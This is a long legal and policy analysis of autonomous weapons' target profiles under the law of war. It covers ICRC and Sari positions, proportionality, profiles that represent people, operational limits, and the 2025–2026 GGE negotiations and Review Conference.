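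Dividing the work among many people makes responsibility harder to assign. Kayser and Pletsch note that "the user" is a simplification for intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators, who each have a different role. The engineers may have known the error rate, the intelligence officers the traffic and the commander the purpose of the attack, without anyone putting these together. Boulanin and colleagues also warn of a "moral buffer", where users come to see the machine as responsible for the consequences. The US Senate committee's bill would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association. That wording keeps people responsible but doesn't specify which people, or what they should have known.

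PAX's requirement that users be able to explain an attack afterwards matters most here. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, investigators could establish which criteria it had applied and criticise them as too broad. If a weapon with a learned profile struck a lorry, investigators might find only that the lorry scored 0.93 and the threshold was 0.90. Ten states told the GGE in 2021 that a weapon nobody can understand or explain reduces the operator's control and prevents investigation. Records of who approved the profile, what the tests covered and what the commander was told would not explain the score, but they would show whether someone had ignored a risk that the tests had revealed.

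## What the law of war requires before a broad profile is activated

The general rules of the law of war apply to attacks, whatever weapon carries them out, and none mentions target profiles. Most of these rules require the attacker to judge the target before striking it, but the user of an autonomous weapon has no particular target to judge when activating it. Lawyers disagree about whether the user must judge every possible target in advance or can leave part of the judgement until the weapon has found a possible target.

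### Every strike the weapon could make

The ICRC takes the first view in its October 2025 position paper. When users activate a weapon, they must ensure that any strike it could make would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, presumably including regular morning traffic on a road.

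This duty depends on what counts as an attack. The First Additional Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". That does not settle whether a weapon that strikes five vehicles makes one attack or five, or whether an attack begins at launch or when the weapon detects something. The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack but holds that all of them begin at activation, because people cannot make a legal assessment after that. It compares this with the 1996 rules on mines, under which several duties that normally govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine. On this view, a commander who launches a munition that could strike five vehicles must be able to justify all five attacks at launch.

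The law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC gives two examples. In the first, a user activates a weapon against a type of enemy vehicle, such as a troop carrier, in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the second, the user activates the weapon without knowing what else, if anything, could trigger it besides enemy military vehicles.

The second example is more demanding because it applies even when no civilian vehicle is nearby. A commander who never asked what else would match the profile would have broken the law even if the weapon hit only troop carriers. The ICRC compares this to firing blind. If the ICRC is right, a commander who knows only that a munition "targets armoured vehicles" cannot lawfully use it until someone has found out what else sets it off.

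It is less clear how strictly to read the first example. The narrow profile described earlier matched 16 military vehicles and an average of 1.5 civilian ones in an area with 300 civilian vehicles. Its user can expect a civilian match, so on a literal reading the attack would be indiscriminate even though about 91% of the matches are military. The ICRC gives no acceptable rate of civilian matches. But elsewhere in the paper it wants users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which suggests it does not demand zero risk.

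Users also need to know how the sensors work, how darkness or bad weather affects them, and how the enemy might deceive them. The ICRC points out that this is already true of ordinary guided weapons. Someone who uses a laser-guided bomb has to know that a smokescreen can interfere with the laser.

### Objects that are military by nature

An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Nature, location, purpose and use differ greatly in how well a target profile can capture them.

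| Ground | Example | What a weapon would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank, warship or military radar | The object's own physical signature |
| Use | A hotel that is housing troops | Who is inside at the moment |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | What the enemy intends to do |
| Location | A hill | What holding that ground is worth in the current battle |

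A tank's physical features are closely connected to the reason an army may attack it. In the other three cases, the reason depends largely on people's actions and plans, which a sensor pointed at the object will usually miss.

The ICRC illustrates the difference with a submarine and a truck. A profile based on the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship. A profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over is very likely to match similar trucks carrying civilians fleeing the fighting. A better sensor might not help, because the trucks could be the same model and differ only in who is driving.

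A vehicle's status can change. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to take soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A profile that correctly matched it in the afternoon could match it again in the evening, after the army has returned it to its owner. In case of doubt, the law also presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The user of a truck profile would have to overcome that presumption for every truck in the area before launching the weapon.

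An object that is military by nature is a lawful target only if it also meets the second condition. A tank in a museum does not, because attacking it offers no military advantage. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, argues that a user can presume that objects such as enemy tanks meet both conditions if the attack is tightly limited in space and time. The presumption becomes more doubtful as the attack covers a wider area or lasts longer, or as the profile's criteria become broader. A weapon's library of target types looks rather like the list of lawful target categories that, as Brehm recalls, states considered in the 1970s and rejected in favour of a definition that depends on context.

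Choosing only targets that are military by nature also does not stop a profile from matching other objects. The troop carrier in the ICRC's first example is military by nature, but the attack is indiscriminate because of what else the profile matches. A user therefore needs both a suitable kind of target and a profile that matches little else in that area.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

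A weapon is *indiscriminate by nature* if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Nobody may use such a weapon anywhere. An *indiscriminate attack* is an unlawful use of a weapon that may be lawful in other circumstances. The ICRC judges a weapon by its normal or expected circumstances of use, and an attack by the circumstances of that attack.

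A broad profile usually makes particular uses of a weapon unlawful, rather than the weapon itself. A weapon that strikes any hot engine is lawful to use in a desert that holds only an armoured column. It would be unlawful in itself only if the army expected its normal use to be in places like towns.

Opacity is more likely than a broad profile to make the weapon itself unlawful. The ICRC argues that if a weapon's workings prevent people from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, they cannot direct it at a specific target, so it is indiscriminate by nature. The clearest case is a weapon that changes its own target profile after activation.

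The argument is harder to apply to a learned profile that stays fixed, because thorough tests may predict its matches even if nobody can explain them. The ICRC's wording does not settle whether good predictions would be enough. The ICRC condemns weapons whose output users cannot "understand, predict or explain" in one place, but requires in another that users can do all three. As with Moyes's proposed ban on opaque learned profiles, a strict reading would rule out almost every neural network, while a looser one would allow those tested well enough for the place where they will be used.

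Suppose an army has thoroughly tested a ship recogniser in one sea, where it almost never matches a civilian vessel. Using it there may be lawful. Sending the same weapon to a strait full of fishing boats that nobody has tested it on would be an indiscriminate attack under the ICRC's second example. If the army bought it for use in any waters and had no idea how it would behave in most of them, a reviewer could reasonably reject the weapon altogether. A state can therefore sometimes keep a weapon lawful by limiting the uses it approves, provided commanders respect those limits.

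### What verifying a target involves

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines one of the precautionary duties in much more detail. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. He divides this duty into four elements:

1. *Gathering information* about the possible target and its surroundings.
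2. *Assessing the reliability* of that information.
3. *Legal characterisation*, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective and whether any other rule forbids attacking it.
4. *Individuation*, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the other three steps were about.

The fourth element causes most of the difficulty. Sari argues that the duty concerns the specific person or object to be attacked, and that knowing its category is not enough. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives by nature and still not know whether the object the sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

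He finds support for this in court rulings and military manuals. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. They looked at who was targeted in each incident. The Danish and Norwegian manuals likewise state that after a target is put on an approved list, attackers have to keep checking the information about it until they strike. In NATO's planned attacks, the last check is "positive identification" immediately before the strike.

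Sari then works out who performs each element in two cases, one modelled on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can learn the features of a target type before a strike. Normally, the operator assigns a particular target to each SPICE-250. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for several types of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns.

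| Element | Modelled on the Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar emissions in its area | The weapon searches for and detects objects that might belong to any of the types |
| Assessing reliability | It compares each signal with its library, to a level of certainty that people have set | It compares each object with learned features, also to a level that people have set |
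| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets | People decide this before launch for every type |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms a particular emitter and dives on it | The weapon classifies and ranks the objects, picks one and tracks it until the strike |

The second weapon does more to determine whether an object belongs to the target category. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its emission, the same feature that defines the category. The second weapon must rely on learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the result depends on how closely the two correspond. Sari thinks that if the weapon also adjusted those features or its own level of certainty, it would be hard to tell whether the weapon was still applying a human's legal decision or making a new one.

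In both cases, people complete the legal characterisation before launch, but they cannot identify the particular object to be struck because there is not yet one to identify. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty of verification at activation, and that the duty continues until the weapon has identified what it will strike.

### Where Sari and the ICRC disagree

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Article 36 (2015) similarly told states that machines do not make "legal judgements". Since people play no further part in selecting the target once the weapon is activated, the ICRC concludes that they must make these determinations before activation.

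Sari thinks this position leads to a dilemma. If only people may perform the legal parts of verification, and individuation is one of them, then no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. A few scholars accept that result, but the ICRC, which would leave many autonomous weapons lawful within strict limits, does not. Sari prefers the alternative, which is to accept that a machine may perform parts of the duty, because Article 57 identifies the people responsible but not the tools they must use. If a weapon holds fire whenever its certainty falls below a suitable level, it implements the rule that attackers must presume civilian status in case of doubt.

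He limits what commanders may delegate. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal. But if waiting for a person would lose nearly all the military advantage, he would allow the machine to perform all four elements, as long as it can do so well enough and the benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

The ICRC has a fairly good answer to the dilemma. In the earlier open-sea example, only four enemy warships could match the profile. If the user knows that a strike on any of them would be lawful, it makes no legal difference which one the weapon hits. The limits the ICRC wants on targets, area and duration are meant to create situations like this. Sari is right that, even here, the weapon selects the specific ship only after launch, but by then the user has already made every legal judgement that matters.

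The disagreement matters in practice when some of the objects that match the profile are protected. The ICRC holds that the user should not activate the weapon in that case, at least if those objects could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Under Sari's analysis, the attack could still be lawful if the weapon, or an operator it reports to, can reliably tell the protected objects from the others before it strikes.

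Sari's view is still strict about broad profiles. A weapon that strikes any hot engine cannot verify its target in a town, because a match there is almost no evidence that the object is military and the weapon has no other way to check. The ICRC and Sari would both condemn the attack. The ICRC would mainly restrict where and against what the army uses the weapon, while Sari could also accept a second sensor or a human check that makes the final identification more reliable.

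Sari's approach depends heavily on how certain a weapon's identification of a target must be, and states disagree on this. He reports that Norway's manual requires a target to be more likely than not lawful, France and Spain want "reasonable certainty", and the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Under a 1987 ICRC commentary, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which many experts consider unrealistic. Sari thinks a fixed level is a mistake because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a wrong identification.

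In the earlier example with 300 civilian vehicles in the area, a match with the narrow profile has about a 91% chance of being military, and a match with the broad profile has about a 10% chance. Every standard would surely rule out the broad profile. With 3,000 civilian vehicles, a match with the narrow profile has a 52% chance of being military, which just passes the Norwegian test but would probably fail the French one.

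Leaving verification to the weapon also has a practical weakness. People set its level of certainty before launch, but the chance that a match is military depends on how much civilian traffic is in the area, which the weapon may not be able to measure. Someone therefore has to assess the area in advance, as the ICRC demands, even if part of the verification happens later.

### Proportionality when the target is unknown

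An attacker judges proportionality by comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, and both depend on the particular target. The harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as those caused by damage to a city's infrastructure. The advantage of destroying the same kind of object can change as the battle develops.

Suppose a weapon will strike one of ten tanks, each equally likely. Nine stand alone, and the tenth is next to a queue where a strike would kill 20 civilians. The expected harm is two deaths, which a commander might consider acceptable, but the actual strike would kill either no civilians or 20, and 20 might be excessive for one tank.

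The ICRC rules out this kind of averaging by requiring every possible strike to be proportionate. If the strike on the tenth tank would be excessive, the user must exclude that tank or not activate the weapon. Sari also rules out averaging, but he argues that proportionality applies only once there is a specific target, so the comparison for the tenth tank has to include the 20 people queuing beside it. His approach, though, requires someone or something to notice the queue after launch.

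Sari sees three ways to do this. The weapon can send its sensor data to people who make the assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, but almost everyone agrees that current AI cannot make such value judgements. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful. The third option is in effect an exclusion profile and, like other exclusion profiles, protects only the civilians the weapon recognises. Sari adds that avoiding all harm to civilian objects would be even harder.

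Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher are more optimistic about automation. In a 2013 article that Brehm discusses, they imagined a weapon with an adjustable limit on the civilian harm it may cause. If the weapon detected the people next to the tenth tank, the limit could prevent a strike. But a limit set at launch is based on the tank's military value at that time, which may have fallen an hour later if the enemy is already retreating.

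States also argue about how much of an operation to weigh together. Several, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together. For example, an army that sends loitering munitions against radars as part of one air attack on the enemy's air defences can consider that wider aim when assessing each strike. If the strikes are unconnected, the user must assess the advantage of each one separately. A commander therefore cannot justify a risky strike on a supply lorry by pointing to the value of a rocket launcher that the weapon might also find.

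The user of an autonomous weapon must still take other precautions. If another available weapon would allow a warning to civilians or a final check of the target, the ICRC says the attacker may have to use that weapon. Acting too fast for anyone to intervene would then count against an autonomous weapon.

### Profiles that represent people

An attacker may target members of the enemy's armed forces, fighters with a continuous combat role in an organised armed group, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Other civilians are protected, and so is anyone who is surrendering or defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Most of these categories depend on what people are doing and why, which no sensor measures directly.

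The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack a thief who wants to help the enemy, because the theft is then direct participation in the fighting. Stealing the weapons to sell them is not direct participation, even though the thief could make exactly the same movements. Article 36's November 2019 policy note on targeting people similarly argues that detecting a firearm does not establish that its holder is a lawful target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

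Surrender is just as difficult to identify, because the law recognises no single way to do it. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to lift the rifle and fire. The wounded may gesture incoherently from pain or lie still.

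The weapon's own strikes also change who is a lawful target. Suppose a weapon makes six strikes on a trench holding 20 fighters. Each strike wounds one person, who survives and still matches the profile. If each strike is equally likely to hit any of the 20, there is a 56% chance that at least one hits someone already wounded, even though all 20 were lawful targets when the user activated the weapon and no civilians were nearby. The ICRC warns that using such weapons in swarms or on a large scale could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

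One common reply is to use the weapon only where civilians are not allowed, such as a fenced border strip. This would reduce the danger to civilians but would not protect a wounded or surrendering soldier. Article 36 also objects that, like an exclusion profile, this restriction could leave people inside the zone to prove they are not targets. Another reply is that future sensors will recognise surrender and wounds. Sensors may well improve, but a weapon would have to recognise, within seconds, gestures that nobody had agreed on beforehand. Human soldiers also make mistakes about this, but they can shout an order and wait for a response.

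Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that weapons could measure doubt and hold fire when it exceeds a set level. This would work best for doubt about whether an object is a person with a gun. It would work much less well for doubt about whether that person is still fighting, because the weapon might identify an armed person with high confidence but have no useful information on whether the person is still fighting.

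The objection from dignity, a form of the process-driven ethics described earlier, applies even when a weapon makes no errors. Article 36 argues that a weapon that kills people because they match a profile treats them as objects, since nobody considers each person individually or has a reason for killing that person in particular. It also fears that such profiles could discriminate, for instance by treating men of military age as fighters.

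Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer the dignity objection by pointing out that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either. This is only partly convincing, because an artillery officer can usually explain why soldiers fired at that place at that time. Defenders can also argue that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, the people spared would have dignity too. This argument is stronger, but it depends on a reduction in deaths that nobody has demonstrated for weapons that target people. A narrower target profile would not answer the dignity objection or other objections based on process.

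The distinction between weapons against people and weapons against objects is also blurred, because a munition that strikes a tank usually kills the crew. They may be wounded or trying to surrender, and they cannot signal this to a heat sensor. Article 36 therefore criticised a 2019 German army paper for concentrating on weapons meant mainly for use against people. Still, tanks are military by nature, whereas a profile for human bodies fits everyone, including civilians.

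The rules are stricter outside combat. The ICRC (2026) warned in an August working paper that police and other security forces might also use anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Human rights law allows them to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. They can hardly judge that in advance for whoever matches a profile.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some states see no need for special rules. The United Kingdom told other governments in 2016 that the law of war would be "capable of dealing with an evolution in automation", as it had been with earlier changes in military technology. According to Sari, several delegations objected in 2026 that the GGE draft's phrase "human judgement and control" is vague and does not clearly reflect any existing rule. But all delegations supported stating that these weapons *must* be used only in accordance with the law of war.

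This view has considerable merit. The existing rules do not depend on the technology, and the ICRC reads them as already prohibiting anyone from sending a heat-seeking weapon into a town without knowing that taxis will match its target profile. The ICRC also derives most of the limits it wants from existing law and says that a rigorous weapon review should already impose many of them.

But it also says that existing law does not answer every question and that states interpret the law differently. Brehm similarly says that the law leaves open what procedures attackers must follow to apply the main targeting rules. Scholars have therefore been able to reach different conclusions. Schmitt and Thurnher saw room for automated judgements about doubt and civilian harm, while Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti concluded that the duty of constant care forbids leaving the final decision to a program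 that nobody can alter in real time.

Disagreement about how much certainty the law requires has larger effects for autonomous weapons, although states that consider the law sufficient can reply that lawyers disagree about every weapon. A level of certainty built into a weapon applies to every match it makes and to every copy the army launches, while a commander who accepts too much doubt about one building makes one bad decision.

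Governments mostly discuss general principles, so it is hard to tell how far apart they are. The scenarios from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, could help because they pair realistic attacks in the air, on land and at sea with questions about how the law applies to each. If two governments that both consider the law sufficient gave opposite answers about the same convoy, it would be hard for both to maintain that the law is clear.

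## Limits on target profiles and the state of negotiations

A user who cannot improve a weapon's target profile can still limit where, when and how often the weapon strikes. Most of the rules that governments have discussed in Geneva are such limits. They affect different parts of the risk, and some do not change which objects match the profile.

### What each limit does

Suppose a loitering munition searches a 5-by-5-kilometre square for three hours. The square holds 20 parked military vehicles, spread evenly, and the munition's target profile matches 80% of them. It also holds 300 civilian vehicles, and every hour another 10 drive in across each kilometre of the boundary. The profile matches 5% of civilian vehicles. These figures are invented.

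If the square has sides of *L* kilometres, the search lasts *T* hours and a fraction *f* of civilian vehicles match, the average number of civilian matches is

*f*(12*L*² + 40*LT*).

The 12*L*² counts the civilian vehicles already in the square and the 40*LT* counts those that arrive during the search.

| Change to the mission | Civilian vehicles encountered | Civilian matches | Civilian share of matches |
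|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 45 | 74% |
| A quarter of the area | 375 | 19 | 82% |
| 30 minutes instead of three hours | 400 | 20 | 56% |
| Both of these limits | 125 | 6 | 61% |
| A profile that matches 0.5% of civilian vehicles, with neither limit | 900 | 4.5 | 22% |

Cutting the area to a quarter removes only 58% of the civilian matches, because traffic comes in across the boundary and the boundary is still half as long. It also removes three quarters of the military vehicles, so the civilian share rises. A smaller area protects civilians best when the user has good intelligence about where the military vehicles are. With all 20 inside the smaller square, the civilian share would be 54%, or 28% if the search also lasted only 30 minutes.

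A shorter duration excludes vehicles that would have arrived later, but not the 300 already there. It also doesn't guarantee that the user's information is recent. Article 36 suggests a separate condition that strikes should follow the user's legal judgement soon enough for it to still fit the circumstances. A munition that searches for half an hour would meet a strict limit on duration. But if it starts twelve hours after the commander assessed the traffic, it could still arrive during a rush hour that nobody had considered.

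If a weapon is allowed fewer target types, it can no longer strike objects that matched only the deleted types. In the earlier example with three types, dropping supply lorries cut the unintended share from 54% to 21%. But a limit on the number of types does not control how broad each one is. "Vehicle" and a particular model of tank each count as one type, so an army could comply with a one-type limit by choosing "vehicle". Negotiators would also have to specify how narrow a type must be.

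A cap on the number of strikes does not change which objects match the target profile. In the first row of the table, five strikes would hit 3.7 civilian vehicles on average and a single strike 0.74. The cap limits the damage a bad profile can do before a person looks again, but it does not make any individual strike safer. Its effect also depends on what counts as one weapon. Fifty drones with one strike each can make fifty strikes, so a useful cap would have to cover the whole group. Even then, the user could launch another group afterwards.

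Keeping civilians out of the area removes unintended objects, but only while the area stays empty. The earlier broad profile matched 180 of 300 civilian vehicles. Suppose an army has cleared the area, but there is a 1% chance that all 300 vehicles return unnoticed. The average number of civilian matches is then 1.8, slightly more than the 1.5 that the narrow profile produced without an evacuation. If the vehicles do return, the broad profile puts 180 of them at risk at once.

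Choosing the settings again for each mission prompts the user to reconsider the other limits, but does not by itself reduce the set of objects that match the target profile. It has no benefit if the user confirms yesterday's settings without checking the traffic.

### When one limit can make up for another

With both limits in the table, the munition matches about 6 civilian vehicles. A profile ten times as discriminating, with neither limit, matches 4.5. Tight limits on area and time can therefore nearly make up for a much worse profile in the number of civilian vehicles at risk. However, the next strike has a 61% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle with the worse profile and both limits, compared with 22% with the better profile and neither limit.

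The user also needs to know the profile's false-positive rate. If a learned profile could match between 0.5% and 20% of civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain, the 125 vehicles would produce between 0.6 and 25 matches, and the user could not work out how small the area should be. Opacity is therefore harder to offset than breadth.

Very tight limits can also remove the reason for using the weapon. If the munition searched a square 500 metres on each side for half an hour, it would on average encounter 13 civilian vehicles and match 0.65 of them to its target profile. But a user who knows a target's position that well could perhaps use an ordinary guided missile instead.

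Finally, offsetting limits harm on average, whereas the ICRC reads the law as requiring every possible strike to be lawful. On that reading, a commander who limits the weapon to one strike still cannot justify a foreseeable strike on a bus.

### The Article 36 and ICRC proposals

Article 36 and the ICRC have both proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36's ban, proposed in November 2019, would cover all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. The ICRC's proposal, submitted to the GGE in August 2026, would prohibit developing or using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

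The ICRC probably took this wording from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which it follows very closely, with one important change. The treaty covers mines "designed" to explode in this way, while the ICRC's clause covers weapons "designed or used" in this way. Under the ICRC's clause, a government could not defend a weapon merely by saying that its designers meant it for vehicles. It is less clear how the clause would apply to a vehicle profile that a person triggers only in rare circumstances.

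Article 36 would address unpredictability by banning learned profiles whose actual triggers the commander does not know and profiles that change after activation without a commander's approval. The ICRC supported a ban on any weapon whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. That would cover unpredictability from any cause, including a long list of target types, and could allow a well-tested neural network. However, reviewers would have to judge how much predictability is enough, which is harder than establishing whether a weapon can change its own profile.

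Only the ICRC's proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. This restriction needs to be combined with others because it does not limit what else will match a weapon's target profile. Article 36 would require commanders to understand how target profiles relate to unintended objects, for weapons it does not propose to ban. It also asked governments whether users should set the number of strikes in each attack, and whether weapons that will strike both civilian and military objects should not be used where the two are mixed.

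### What happened to the GGE's text

The GGE already said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Chair then developed the rolling text, a draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), over three years.

| Provision | December 2025 text | July 2026 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
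|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of strikes | Included | Detailed measures on human control included | Accounts differ |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the weapon | Included | Included, it seems | Dropped, according to Norway and France |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Dropped | No sign of its return |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Dropped, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
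| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Absent | Included | Dropped |

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained almost every practical limit described above. It stated that the limits on target types, area, duration and strikes were meant to let the people responsible anticipate and control the weapon's effects. But it gave no figures, and said only that states "should" take these measures. It also stated that none of the wording had consensus until all of it did.

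The same text would have kept weapons within a defined perimeter and restricted their use to "military objects". The ICRC cites that paragraph as an earlier version of the restriction to military objectives by nature, but its wording is looser because it could also cover objects that are military only through their use. By July the restriction was gone, and the ICRC asked for an explicit "by nature" clause in its place.

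A version dated 5 June came in between. At a preparatory meeting the week after the GGE finished, Ireland said this version had recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability, and for legal reviews after a weapon is modified. Brazil said every earlier version had referred to all three qualities. The December text contains none of those words, so they must have been added or restored in the first half of 2026. Both statements are in the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

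On 3 September, a day before the deadline, the Chair circulated another draft and explained it in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted a paragraph from the December version directing states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law of war. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He kept the predictability terms and added explanations, though some delegations said these terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis for moving forward, and Belgium warned against diluting it further.

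States weakened it considerably over the next two days. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what they cut from the final report, including all four terms about predictability and traceability, the reference to ethics, and the references to design and development. It says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

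The clause on mission parameters seems to have been dropped very late in the negotiations. On 4 September, before the final session, Turkey told the United Nations that it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised. A week later, Norway said the final report was missing the requirement that humans authorise material changes to "mission and target parameters". France also listed limits on such changes among the missing elements. If Norway and France are right, the report has no explicit safeguard against target profiles that change during use.

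IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post report, reports that the two countries also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. If it had applied before every strike, that requirement would have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons. The nearest provision in the December text required a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the weapon's selection and engagement functions. If the deleted clause came from that provision, the news reports overstate its strength.

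According to the Post's account, as relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), American and Russian delegates proposed changes for about 15 hours in a closed session. The two delegations had around ten lawyers each, nearly twice as many as others, and smaller delegations reportedly couldn't keep up. The account relies on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the Post obtained.

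Delegations disagree on how much remains of the limits on target types, area, duration and strikes. Norway said the report lays out basic measures for keeping human control. But the ICRC told the United Nations meeting that the report mostly restates general principles rather than giving specific operational guidance, and the campaign group Maat for Peace was still asking for limits on time, area and target type.

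The December text used the phrases "types of targets" and "parameters of the target(s)" rather than "target profile". The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would have added that term. According to the Chair, the final report's characterization refers to a set of potential targets "or characteristics thereof", which covers much the same idea. Nobody used the term "target profile" when describing the final report at the preparatory meeting.

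The missing term matters less than the missing ban on effects that nobody could anticipate and the missing requirement of predictability. A limit on target types restricts what a user means to strike, while those two provisions would have forced users to find out what else might match a target profile. The remaining requirement, as the Chair describes it, is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. A strict government could read that as covering false positives, but a reluctant one could satisfy it with much less.

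### Why states disagree

Russia told the United Nations that existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also expects these weapons to bring humanitarian advantages. It accepts that humans must keep control but wants each state to decide how. A state could then choose strict limits on area and target types, but other states could not hold it to them.

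The United States says that an international text must state the law accurately and not present good practice as a legal duty. On 3 September its delegate told the United Nations that this was largely a technical exercise, complicated because states are party to different treaties. After the report was adopted, the American delegation wanted more expert work on how the law applies and on when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice.

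The American concern about accuracy is reasonable, since a text that misstates the law could confuse commanders, but it supports labeling a limit as new more than deleting it. The ICRC describes its ban on targeting people and its "by nature" restriction as additions to existing law. American national policy is also uncertain. According to InternetUA, President Trump ordered in June 2026 that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September.

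Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report created no new obligations. It is not a party to the First Additional Protocol, and said that "must" in the text applies to each state only as far as its own obligations go. It told the United Nations that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It also wants to protect research and industry, and rejected any reading that would require states to share source code or training data. Without the training data, outsiders could still test a learned profile, but they would find it much harder to see which civilian vehicles its designers had left out.

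Some states raise more practical concerns. Singapore, which hopes for binding rules eventually, warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join. India wanted more time because the technology is changing quickly, and did not want rules to stigmatise the technology or impede legitimate research.

Supporters of a treaty reply that more discussion will not settle these disagreements. Austria argued that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand said a binding instrument would create common standards and improve compliance. Norway thought states could resolve the missing elements during negotiations and was willing to combine binding rules with non-binding guidelines. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for bans on weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot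 adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

The number of supporting states depends on the proposal. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 parties to the Convention. By early September, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, a majority. Stop Killer Robots also says that 130 countries worldwide favour some kind of binding instrument and about a dozen oppose one. These are campaigners' counts, but even the lowest shows broad support. However, the Convention works by consensus, so a single party can stop the majority from starting negotiations.

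### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. It had to decide what to do with the GGE's report, in particular whether to open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed though openly critical account of the week.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. One suggested change replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Another draft sentence said the new text would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only where necessary.

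On Friday the supporters began to give way, changing their protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

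States adopted that weaker version. According to Jurist, the GGE will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. During the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia repeated that existing law already covers the technology.

The deleted phrase about prohibitions and restrictions would have helped those who want limits on target profiles, because such limits are restrictions. Any state can propose them again, including the December 2025 limits on target types, area, duration and strikes, and the "by nature" restriction. But supporters can no longer cite a mandate that requires the instrument to contain such rules, and any opponent can still block them.

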